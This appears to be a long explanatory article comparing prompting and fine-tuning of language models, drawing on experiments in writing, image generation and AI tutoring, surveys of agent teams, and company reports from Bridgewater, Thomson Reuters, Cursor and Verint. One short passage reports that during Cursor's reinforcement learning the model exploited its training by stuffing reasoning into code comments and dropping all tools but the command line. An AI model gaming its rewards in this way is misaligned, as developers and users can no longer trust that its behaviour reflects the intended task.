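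Part of the improvement seems to come from removing habits that trained readers associate with AI. A detection program flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained writers were less likely to choose prompted passages that looked more like AI text, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés explained almost none of it.

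Training a model on one author's work and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81, with a range of $25 to $276. The trained writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, but the $81 covers only raw text that someone still has to shape and edit. Results were not noticeably better for authors with more text to train on. At the same price of $25 per million tokens, training on the travel company's 2.5 million tokens of old replies would cost about $63, but chats that agents typed in a hurry may not contain much style worth copying.

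Readers never compared a fine-tuned passage directly with a prompted one. The prompted results average three models and 50 authors, while the fine-tuned results come from GPT-4o alone and 30 authors. Each fine-tuned model contributed one passage, so more than 4,000 judgements cover only 30 pieces of text. The human writers were imitating someone else, which may not have brought out their best work. As support, Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a quiz that *The New York Times* ran in 2026. It asked people to choose between passages written by AI and by human authors, and 54% of the more than 86,000 who took part preferred the AI text. That margin is smaller than any of those for the fine-tuned models.

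### What people gain by changing their prompts

A company that upgrades its base model may need to change its prompts to get the full benefit. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) used an experiment with 1,893 people in December 2023 to measure how much such changes matter. Each participant had 25 minutes and at least ten attempts to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image model. Some used DALL-E 2 and others the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which. A program measured how similar the generated images were to the target.

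People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target, and they wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts, the researchers ran everyone's prompts again on both models. Let q(m, n) be the average similarity when DALL-E m receives prompts that people wrote for DALL-E n. The total gain then splits into two parts:

q(3, 3) − q(2, 2) = [q(3, 2) − q(2, 2)] + [q(3, 3) − q(3, 2)]

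The first bracket is the gain from giving the old prompts to the new model (0.0084), and the second is the further gain from the new prompts (0.0079). The model accounted for 51% of the improvement and people's changed prompts for 49%, though the estimate for the prompts is less certain. The total gain was modest, at about a fifth of the normal spread between results.

The new prompts brought no clear benefit when the researchers gave them to DALL-E 2, which apparently couldn't use the extra detail. Participants who were worse at the task gained more from the better model, but the benefit of changing prompts did not clearly depend on skill. Without any training in writing prompts, participants improved by seeing what the model produced and trying again.

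A third group used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, in which GPT-4 silently rewrote each prompt before passing it to the image model. This group still did better than people using DALL-E 2, but the rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage. GPT-4 often added details or slightly changed the meaning, which might make a picture more attractive but also makes it less like the target. Unlike a prompt optimiser, GPT-4 had no score that reflected what the person was trying to achieve.

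The experiment tested one upgrade between two image models that are now old, so the even split may not apply to text or to newer systems. The experiment still gives the travel company a reason to revise its system prompt after changing models, and to be careful with software that rewrites customers' requests without showing them the new wording.

### Better practice, worse exams

Only the output mattered in the image experiment, but a person who uses a model to learn something can get good output while learning less. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without any help.

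The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some students had only their books and notes. Others also had a plain chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 with a short prompt containing the problem and an instruction to act as a tutor. A third group had GPT-4 with a longer prompt that included the correct solution, common mistakes and teachers' advice on how to respond to them. It also told the model to give hints without revealing the answer. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the effects on students' scores:

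| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Chatbot with teachers' instructions | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Compared with books and notes, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The chatbot with the teachers' instructions raised practice scores by 127% and almost eliminated the harm to exam scores, but did not improve them. The confidence interval for its effect on exam scores runs from about three points worse than books and notes to two points better.

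Bastani and colleagues considered whether the plain chatbot had taught students wrong methods. The most common message from students was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent that message themselves, GPT-4 got the problem right only 51% of the time. But students did not do clearly worse on exam questions when the chatbot had tended to make reasoning errors on the matching practice problems, though there was weak evidence of such an effect for arithmetic errors. The researchers concluded that the main problem was students using the chatbot as a crutch. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on such problems, but that alone wouldn't stop a student from copying its answers.

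The two chatbots differed both in the information the model had about each problem and in what it had to withhold, so the experiment can't show which part of the longer prompt protected learning. It also doesn't show that every plain chatbot harms learning.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some students could use AI, including a ChatGPT account with GPT-4o. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, they scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

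How the students used the chatbot may explain part of the difference from the Turkish results. In the conversation logs, 61% of AI users worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and only 9% had it do the work for them. Those who had it do the work submitted better essays that day, but their essays were no longer better a week later, when they wrote without AI. Students chose how to use the tool, so the two groups may also have differed in motivation or ability. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) also found a benefit, among 334 university students preparing for an exam in which they were paid for good results.

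### Training a model to follow teaching instructions

The Turkish teachers had to rely on GPT-4 to obey an instruction that runs against its training, since developers usually reward a model for answering the question. Google trained LearnLM to follow such instructions more reliably. *LearnLM* (LearnLM Team, 2024) explains that the team did not train the model in one style of teaching because good tutoring differs between subjects, ages and cultures. The team preferred to let teachers and developers describe what they want in the prompt. It also judged that fine-tuning a model for each application costs too much and needs repeating too often as base models improve.

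Each training conversation therefore began with a different system instruction describing the teaching in that conversation. The instructions had to be specific, because a vague one doesn't help to predict the tutor's next reply and the model learns to ignore it. The team then collected people's judgements of how well replies followed the instructions and used them for reinforcement learning, which worked much better than training on example conversations alone. All this material was mixed into Gemini's general post-training data so that the model wouldn't lose its existing abilities.

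To test the result, educators played students in 49 scenarios, and other educators compared the conversations on a seven-point scale. All the models received the same instructions. On average, the judges preferred LearnLM with a strength of 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model behind it, 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 31% over GPT-4o. These percentages measure how strongly the judges preferred LearnLM, not how often it won. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro isolates the effect of the extra training fairly well. But the educators playing students were experienced tutors who already knew the material, so the test measured whether the teaching looked good, not whether anyone learned from it.

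*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a 2025 trial that measured learning among 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. The pupils used Eedi's mathematics website, which offered either a written hint or a chat with a tutor when they got a question wrong. In some chats, a version of LearnLM built on Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted the messages, and a human tutor approved or changed each one. The model's prompt included the pupil's wrong answer, the probable misunderstanding behind it, and an instruction to ask guiding questions.

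Pupils got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time after a chat with LearnLM, 60.7% after a human tutor's help and 56.2% after a hint. LearnLM's lead over human tutors is uncertain, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4 points. Pupils switched between human tutors and LearnLM from one chat to the next, so the trial couldn't measure the effect of using either one for months.

The tutors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged or with only one or two characters changed, and found only five factual errors. When they made larger changes, they most often adjusted the pace, because the drafts kept adding questions after a pupil had understood or lost patience. A checker that looked only for guiding questions would have passed many of these drafts, but the tutors could see that following the instruction so faithfully was annoying the pupil.

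No pupils used ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash with the same prompt, so the trial does not show how much the fine-tuning contributed. The benefit may also not have lasted. The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) describes a newer study in which Eedi's AI tutor matched human tutors during sessions but did not raise standardised test scores.

### Classroom trials with newer models

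Google has since added LearnLM's teaching abilities to its main Gemini models. In *Teaching with Gemini*, the LearnLM Team and Fab AI (2026) tested Gemini's Guided Learning feature with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone from October to December 2025. They randomly assigned 24 mathematics classes to use it in half their lessons and 24 to continue as usual. The students used Gemini 2.5 Pro at first and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks.

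Classes with Gemini gained 0.258 standard deviations more on an independent test than the other classes, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. The interval around this estimate is wide, from 0.027 to 0.488. Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most. Teachers planned each lesson, had students share a device in pairs and led a discussion afterwards, so the result reflects the whole lesson and not just the software. The teachers of the other classes received the same training, but no class used Gemini without Guided Learning.

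*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials, which included 7,200 students over three semesters from spring 2025 to spring 2026. Instructors built whatever tools they thought would help their own classes, including tutors that asked questions, practice exams and simulated clients to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or one term later. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations when each class counted equally and by 0.32 when each student did.

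But course-specific tools don't always help. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course website by 0.90. Students may have used the tutor instead of doing exercises that would have taught them more.

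Li, Bray and colleagues credit their better result to letting instructors design and revise the tools. That is plausible, but their trial had no group that used a standard chatbot and was too small to show which designs worked. Writing the instructions also took persistence. One instructor changed a prompt several times and still couldn't stop the model from giving away answers to discussion questions.

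A smaller trial in British schools, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), found that students with access to a tutoring platform called Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher in science than students who revised as usual. But 31% of the students did not take the final test, and more of these were in the comparison group, which could have biased the result.

### What users' opinions miss

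Students' opinions did not reliably reflect how much they had learned. In the Turkish trial, those with the plain chatbot did worse on the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those with the teachers' version thought they had done significantly better, although they hadn't. In the trial at 19 universities, exam scores rose but ratings in course evaluations did not. A company that relies on satisfaction surveys could therefore keep a harmful tool or drop a useful one.

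Practice scores can also mislead. *Beyond Access* (2026) compared statistics students who could use a language model freely with others who also received guidance on writing prompts. The guided students asked for more help with their reasoning. They did not consistently do better when practicing with the model, and the groups differed most clearly on one of the quizzes taken without it. The final exam results were inconclusive.

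The same problem can arise at work. Contractor and Reyes describe a 2026 experiment in which software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library scored substantially worse on a later test without AI than those who didn't. In another study, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones.

A travel company might give its assistant to newly hired agents as well as to customers. The agents' replies would probably improve at once, and customers and agents might both be pleased. The company would have to test the agents without the assistant to find out whether they were also learning the entry rules. If they weren't learning them, it could have the assistant ask new agents for their own answer before showing them its draft.

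## What surveys, platform records and company reports show

Most companies that deploy a model have no controlled trial to guide their choice of method. They occasionally describe the results in public. Surveys, product notices and company reports show which methods people use in practice and what those methods cost to maintain. These sources are weaker evidence about output quality, because a company may accept slightly worse answers if they are cheaper or faster, and nobody knows how the same product would have done with the other method.

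### How 20 teams built their agents

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are systems where a model uses software tools to carry out a series of steps. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed the engineers behind 20 systems, for 30 to 90 minutes each. They also ran a 47-question online survey that received 306 valid responses, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot use. The figures on fine-tuning come only from the interviews.

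Fourteen of the 20 teams used models without further training, five used supervised fine-tuning, and one, working on scientific discovery, used reinforcement learning. Two of the five fine-tuned routinely because knowledge of the business improved the results. The other three did so only for corporate clients that had suitable data and enough work to justify the cost. Four of the five also used off-the-shelf models in the same system.

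The teams that avoided training gave mainly practical reasons. Fine-tuning took a lot of work, and they would have to repeat it whenever the base model changed. Two teams said existing models already met their needs. Many also found that the price of a leading model was negligible compared with the wages of the doctors or engineers whose time it saved.

A need for fast responses could favor fine-tuning instead. Four systems had a strict limit on response time, and three of those used fine-tuning. One was a voice agent, which has to reply at the pace of a conversation. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a travel company that wants AI to answer its telephone has more reason to train a small model than one that wants AI to answer its emails.

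A sample of 20 teams is so small that the true share doing no training could lie anywhere from about 46% to 88%, even if Pan and colleagues had picked the teams at random. They instead started with contacts at large technology companies, widened the search from there, and looked for systems that real users already relied on. Teams whose prompts or fine-tuning had failed were therefore unlikely to be included.

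Few of these teams could have known which method gave better output. Fifteen of the 20 had no fixed set of test cases with expected answers, and relied on user feedback, monitoring, or trials that gave different users different versions. Their choices are good evidence that prompting was often adequate and convenient in 2025, but provide little evidence about whether a trained model would have done better.

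Among 53 deployed systems in the same survey, 34% used prompts people had written by hand, and another 45% used prompts people had drafted with a model's help. Only 9% used a prompt optimiser. About half of the systems had prompts shorter than 500 tokens, while some had prompts longer than 10,000. In the interviews, the long prompts mostly belonged to agents that dealt with outside customers and needed many safeguards, as the travel company's assistant would.

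### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through a self-service platform in August 2023. By the following spring, thousands of companies had trained hundreds of thousands of models on it, according to company figures in The Decoder. OpenAI is now closing the service in stages, which OpenAI lists on its page of planned shutdowns:

| Date | Who can no longer start a training job |
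|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | Everyone else |

Customers can keep using a model they have fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the base model it was built on. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are due to shut down on 14 January 2027, so a company that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 5 January would normally lose its model nine days later.

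*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes OpenAI's email explaining the decision to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats" and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". It was therefore "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". A year earlier, in its guide for businesses, OpenAI had compared an ordinary GPT model to a shop-bought suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit.

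The explanation fits the experiments in which better base models needed less training, and OpenAI can see how many customers use each service. But the explanation combines a claim about quality with claims about cost and speed, and the email included no comparison of outputs. OpenAI also earns money when customers send long prompts to its general models.

A company can close a product for reasons unrelated to whether the method works. On the same page, for example, OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for its service for storing reusable prompts and advised customers to keep the text in their own software.

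Other companies still sell fine-tuning. Sawers reports that Google offers it for Gemini models and Amazon for Claude models. Microsoft trains copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and plans to keep them running for a year after training ends. Companies can also train open models themselves.

Sawers reports that Laurie Voss of Arize thinks the field has split between a few companies with specialist teams, which train models more than ever, and everyone else, who improve the prompts, tools and tests around a model without training it. Arize sells software for monitoring such systems, and Sawers wrote the article for Tessl, which sells testing tools and skill files for coding agents, so both companies benefit if customers take the second approach.

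### A hedge fund's reading tasks

Thinking Machines Lab, which sells the training that OpenAI is giving up, draws the opposite conclusion. In an October 2026 review of the first year of Tinker, its training service, it reported that business customers had trained models that beat the leading general models at the customers' own tasks. It listed finance, hardware design, search and specialised coding among the successes. In its view, the demand had always existed, but few companies had customised models because the tools were poor.

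One of these customers, the investment firm Bridgewater, has published a detailed account. Its staff wrote Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, which describes six document-sorting tasks. In one, a model classifies news articles by whether they matter to a senior investor. In another, it finds the point in an email where the standard text begins. Investors can make these judgements easily but find them hard to explain.

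Average accuracy on the six tasks was as follows:

| Model and method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leading general models, with a plain statement of the task | About 50% |
| Leading general models, with instructions from experts | Mid-70s |
| Best general model tested | 78.2% |
| Qwen model, before training | 44.8% |
| Qwen model, after a standard form of reinforcement fine-tuning | 73.5% |
| Qwen model, after an improved form | 84.7% |

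Better instructions improved results by much more than the final gap between the trained model and the best prompted one. The experts also redefined some tasks. For news articles, they added a label for stories that were relevant but uninteresting, such as a small company's stock market listing. Prompt optimisers then failed to improve results further, which suggests that the experts had already written down most of what they could put into words.

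Fine-tuning raised accuracy further than prompting did, but only after a good deal of work. With the standard method, the trained model was less accurate than the best prompted one. Bridgewater improved it by changing how it mixed the tasks during training, how much each step could change the model, and which earlier version of the model served as a guide. Removing the change to the mixing lowered accuracy by about 12 points.

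Bridgewater first bought labels from people without investment experience, and models trained on them did badly because many labels were wrong. Having experts check every label would have cost too much, so the team trained a model on the flawed data, had it label the same documents, and sent experts only the cases where the model's label differed from the original. A travel company could use the same method to find doubtful replies in its old chats.

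The trained model made about 30% fewer mistakes than the best general model and cost about one-fourteenth as much per task. Both companies benefit from these figures, which come from their own evaluation, as The Decoder pointed out. The account doesn't give the size of the test set, so readers can't judge how much of the 6.5-point lead might be due to chance. The newest OpenAI model it names is GPT-5.4, which several releases have since surpassed.

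Selective publication makes such results look more typical than they are. Suppose 100 companies each train a model, and trained models are on average no better than prompted ones, but the difference varies between companies with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the differences follow a bell curve and only the companies with a gain publish, the average published gain is

5 × √(2/π) ≈ 4 points

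Training would be as likely to hurt a randomly chosen company as to help it, but everyone reading the 50 or so reports would conclude that it helps. The Bridgewater result may be genuine for Bridgewater, but another company can't use it to estimate its own chance of success.

### From BloombergGPT to a legal model

Some companies have gone beyond fine-tuning. In 2023 Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, from scratch on a roughly even mix of financial and general text. Later that year, researchers found that GPT-4 did better on several of the same public financial tests, though not all. The two models differed in too many ways for the comparison to show whether the financial text had helped. Still, the case shows that a specialised model can outperform its contemporaries and then be overtaken on some tests by a newer general model.

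Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal databases and owns the Reuters news agency, tried commercial models and fairly simple LoRA training before it turned to an open model, according to Lorica (2026) in *What I learned from companies training their own models*. These early models got better at the tasks the company had chosen and worse at others. That matches the losses seen in experiments, but it doesn't prove that LoRA caused them, since the company later changed its data, base model and training methods as well.

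*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model made by adjusting all the weights of Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters that already followed instructions. The team first trained the model toward a published set of values, then continued the pretraining, and then used preference training and reinforcement learning. Throughout, they ran a small set of general tests to catch any loss of ability early.

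The continued pretraining used 200 billion tokens, about 80,000 times as many as in the replies from the travel company's 5,000 chats. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* describes the mixture as roughly equal parts company documents, artificial examples of professional tasks and general material. The general material serves as replay.

Chen, Parker and colleagues put the cost of the final training run at under $450,000, about 1% of the total. The whole effort cost about $40 million, including staff, experts, outside suppliers and earlier experiments. Much of the rest went into research and software that the company can reuse. Kardos-Nyheim (2026), in *How we built Thomson*, writes that senior lawyers worked full-time for months just to write scoring guides for the hardest research questions.

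Unlike many company reports, this one compares the trained model with its own base model:

| Test (scores out of 100) | Qwen3.5 | Thomson |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten legal tests | 73.3 | 78.4 |
| Legal research reports | 87.3 | 88.9 |
| Longer legal tasks, from the company Harvey | 70.6 | 85.7 |
| Following instructions | 85.6 | 91.4 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 |
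| Factual accuracy | 76.2 | 73.7 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |
| Overall average | 73.0 | 78.5 |

Training on this scale improved legal work without the drop in instruction-following that is common in smaller projects. The overall gain of 5.5 points is an average across 24 equally weighted tests. Political neutrality rose by 45.8 points, which by itself adds 45.8 / 24, or 1.9 points, to that average. About a third of the overall gain therefore comes from a change in how the model treats politics, which may matter a great deal to a news company but isn't an improvement in legal skill.

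The team's results show losses of 2.5 points in factual accuracy and 6.4 points in robustness, although the team calls coding the only area with mild forgetting.

Newer general models had meanwhile almost matched Thomson's average of 78.4 on the legal tests, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 78.3 and GLM-5.2 at 78.1. A company that had waited and switched models would have got most of the improvement without training anything. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* likewise judges the gain relatively small and says that Thomson Reuters will have to persuade customers it is worth the price.

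Two other comparisons look more impressive, but their results may owe more to the documents Thomson's system could search than to its training. In both tests it could search the company's licensed databases, while its rivals searched the web. Experts who rated more than 3,000 conversations without knowing which system wrote them preferred Thomson's system to each of five from OpenAI and Anthropic. Kardos-Nyheim reports that 83% of the claims in its research reports held up when checked against the cited source, compared with 65% and 68% for two leading general models. A travel company would similarly be unable to tell how much training had helped if it gave its hotel catalogue to a trained assistant but not to a prompted one.

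Thomson Reuters had reasons besides quality for owning a model. Kardos-Nyheim writes that customers worried about depending on another company's technology and prices, and a company that owns its model can decide when to change it. Joel Hron, the chief technology officer, told Lorica that the company's model, Thomson, accounts for 5% to 10% of model use in CoCounsel, its legal assistant. Thomson mainly reviews large collections of contracts, where a low price per document matters most, while models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google handle much of the other work.

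### Two companies that train coding models

C3 AI, which sells business software, has an internal programming system that doesn't appear in public training data. Lorica reports that models passed 11% of the company's coding tests when given the documentation through retrieval. With agents and tools, leading general models passed about 60%, but each response took around two minutes.

C3 AI responded by training its own model, Narwhal, and has trained five generations of it as better open models appeared. Lorica takes the figures as a sign that the general models had the information but had not learned how the system worked. The figures also show that a better setup could raise success by about 49 points without changing the weights. The two-minute wait is the clearest argument for training here, since neither figure measures Narwhal or shows how much the training added.

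The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters. Cursor continued the pretraining on a large body of text that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks, in which the model worked with the same tools that it would use in the editor.

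| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, its developer's figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | None | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The size of the gain depends heavily on how the models are tested. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scores 8.6 points higher than Kimi when both run in Cursor's own software, but less than one point higher than the score Kimi's developer reported with a different setup. Composer 2 was trained with Cursor's tools and Kimi was not, so part of its advantage may be familiarity with them. That familiarity still benefits Cursor's customers, who use the same tools.

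The largest gain came on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its engineers' real requests. The requests are vague and short, typically 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 on the public tests Cursor examined. They also call for larger changes, typically 181 lines of code instead of 7 to 10. Training may have taught the model to fill in what programmers leave unsaid, which would reduce the need for detailed instructions. But CursorBench differs from the public tests in many other ways, and Cursor designed both the test and the model.

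Training also created problems. At one stage the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the command line. Cursor watched for such problems and adjusted the rewards to discourage them. A company without staff to do this might not notice the problems until customers complained.

GPT-5.4, a general model, scored 63.9 on CursorBench, slightly more than Composer 2. Cursor argues for Composer 2 largely on price, since it cost much less to run than models of similar accuracy. *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that by June 2026 Cursor had moved on to a model of more than 1.5 trillion parameters that it pretrained itself.

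### The cost of keeping up with new models

Every company that rents a model eventually has to move to another one. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. It will retire the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 in January 2027, after 21 months.

Fine-tuning is harder to justify when the model will be available only for a short time. In the earlier travel company example, which uses invented figures, training costs $5,000 and saves $27 a day. If the model runs for a full year, the company saves about $9,900. If notice of the shutdown arrives the day after training, the company may save only about $4,900, slightly less than it spent, and must pay to train a replacement. Running an open model itself avoids the deadline, but the company has to maintain the servers, and the model will fall behind newer ones.

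Moving prompts to a new model can also cause problems. Pan and colleagues describe teams that kept an old model running beside a new one because the upgrade broke an agent they had tuned to the old model's behavior. Yang and colleagues found that requirements a prompt leaves unstated are especially likely to go unmet after an update.

Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, studied such a move at Verint, which sells customer service software. Verint has more than a dozen products that use language models, and has had to replace the models about once a year. The product they studied answers questions from a company's documents, mostly for call centre staff, and handles 5.3 million interactions a month. Its model, Claude 3 Haiku, was about to be withdrawn.

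The team first had to work out how far it could trust its automatic checker. People graded a sample of answers by hand, and on Verint's own test questions the best checker accepted 90.5% of the correct answers but also 37.5% of the wrong ones. If t is the true share of correct answers, the checker will on average pass a share m:

m = 0.905 × t + 0.375 × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives (m − 0.375) / 0.53. If the checker passes 80% of one model's answers and 85% of another's, the true rates are about 80% and 90%, so the real gap is nearly twice the measured one. Casey and colleagues used a version of this correction that also accounts for how few answers were graded by hand.

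Most of the candidates did at least as well as the old model when given the prompt that Verint had written for the old model. Qwen3-32B was about 10 points more accurate on Verint's questions and 6 points more accurate on HotpotQA, a public test. At first it often broke the required output format, but adding examples to the prompt quickly solved this. Two open models from OpenAI had similar trouble, and Verint dropped them.

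The team then tried to improve the prompt for another candidate, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Two rewrites followed Amazon's advice on writing prompts. An Amazon tool produced a third, and an optimiser in the DSPy toolkit produced two more. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with the old prompt, in percentage points, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| New prompt | Verint's questions | HotpotQA |
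|---|---|---|
| Key instructions in capitals | +2.6 (−2.0 to 7.6) | +1.7 (−1.1 to 4.6) |
| Capitals, plus a request for evidence | +2.0 (−2.3 to 6.5) | 0.0 (−2.7 to 2.6) |
| Amazon's tool | +2.5 (−1.6 to 7.0) | −3.3 (−6.6 to −0.1) |
| DSPy, rewarded for matching the reference wording | +8.0 (3.0 to 13.7) | −0.5 (−4.0 to 3.1) |
| DSPy, rewarded by the automatic checker | +6.6 (1.7 to 12.2) | −2.2 (−5.9 to 1.4) |

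No rewrite was clearly better on both tests. The DSPy prompts did well on Verint's questions, but they also raised the share the model declined to answer from 2.1% to 6.4% or 7.5%. Verint might accept that because it prefers a refusal to a confident error. The gain on Verint's questions did not carry over to HotpotQA.

In the image experiment by Jahani and colleagues, by contrast, people's new prompts accounted for about half the benefit of a better model. Those participants could keep revising their prompts, while Verint tested five rewrites of a prompt already used with customers for two years. Verint's prompt also set a fairly simple task, which was to answer only from the supplied documents. Verint's tests were small, so they could also have missed a modest improvement.

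When the travel company's model is withdrawn, the company could reasonably start by running its existing prompt on several replacements with the same set of customer requests and comparing the results. It can reuse those requests about a year later, when the next model is due to be withdrawn.
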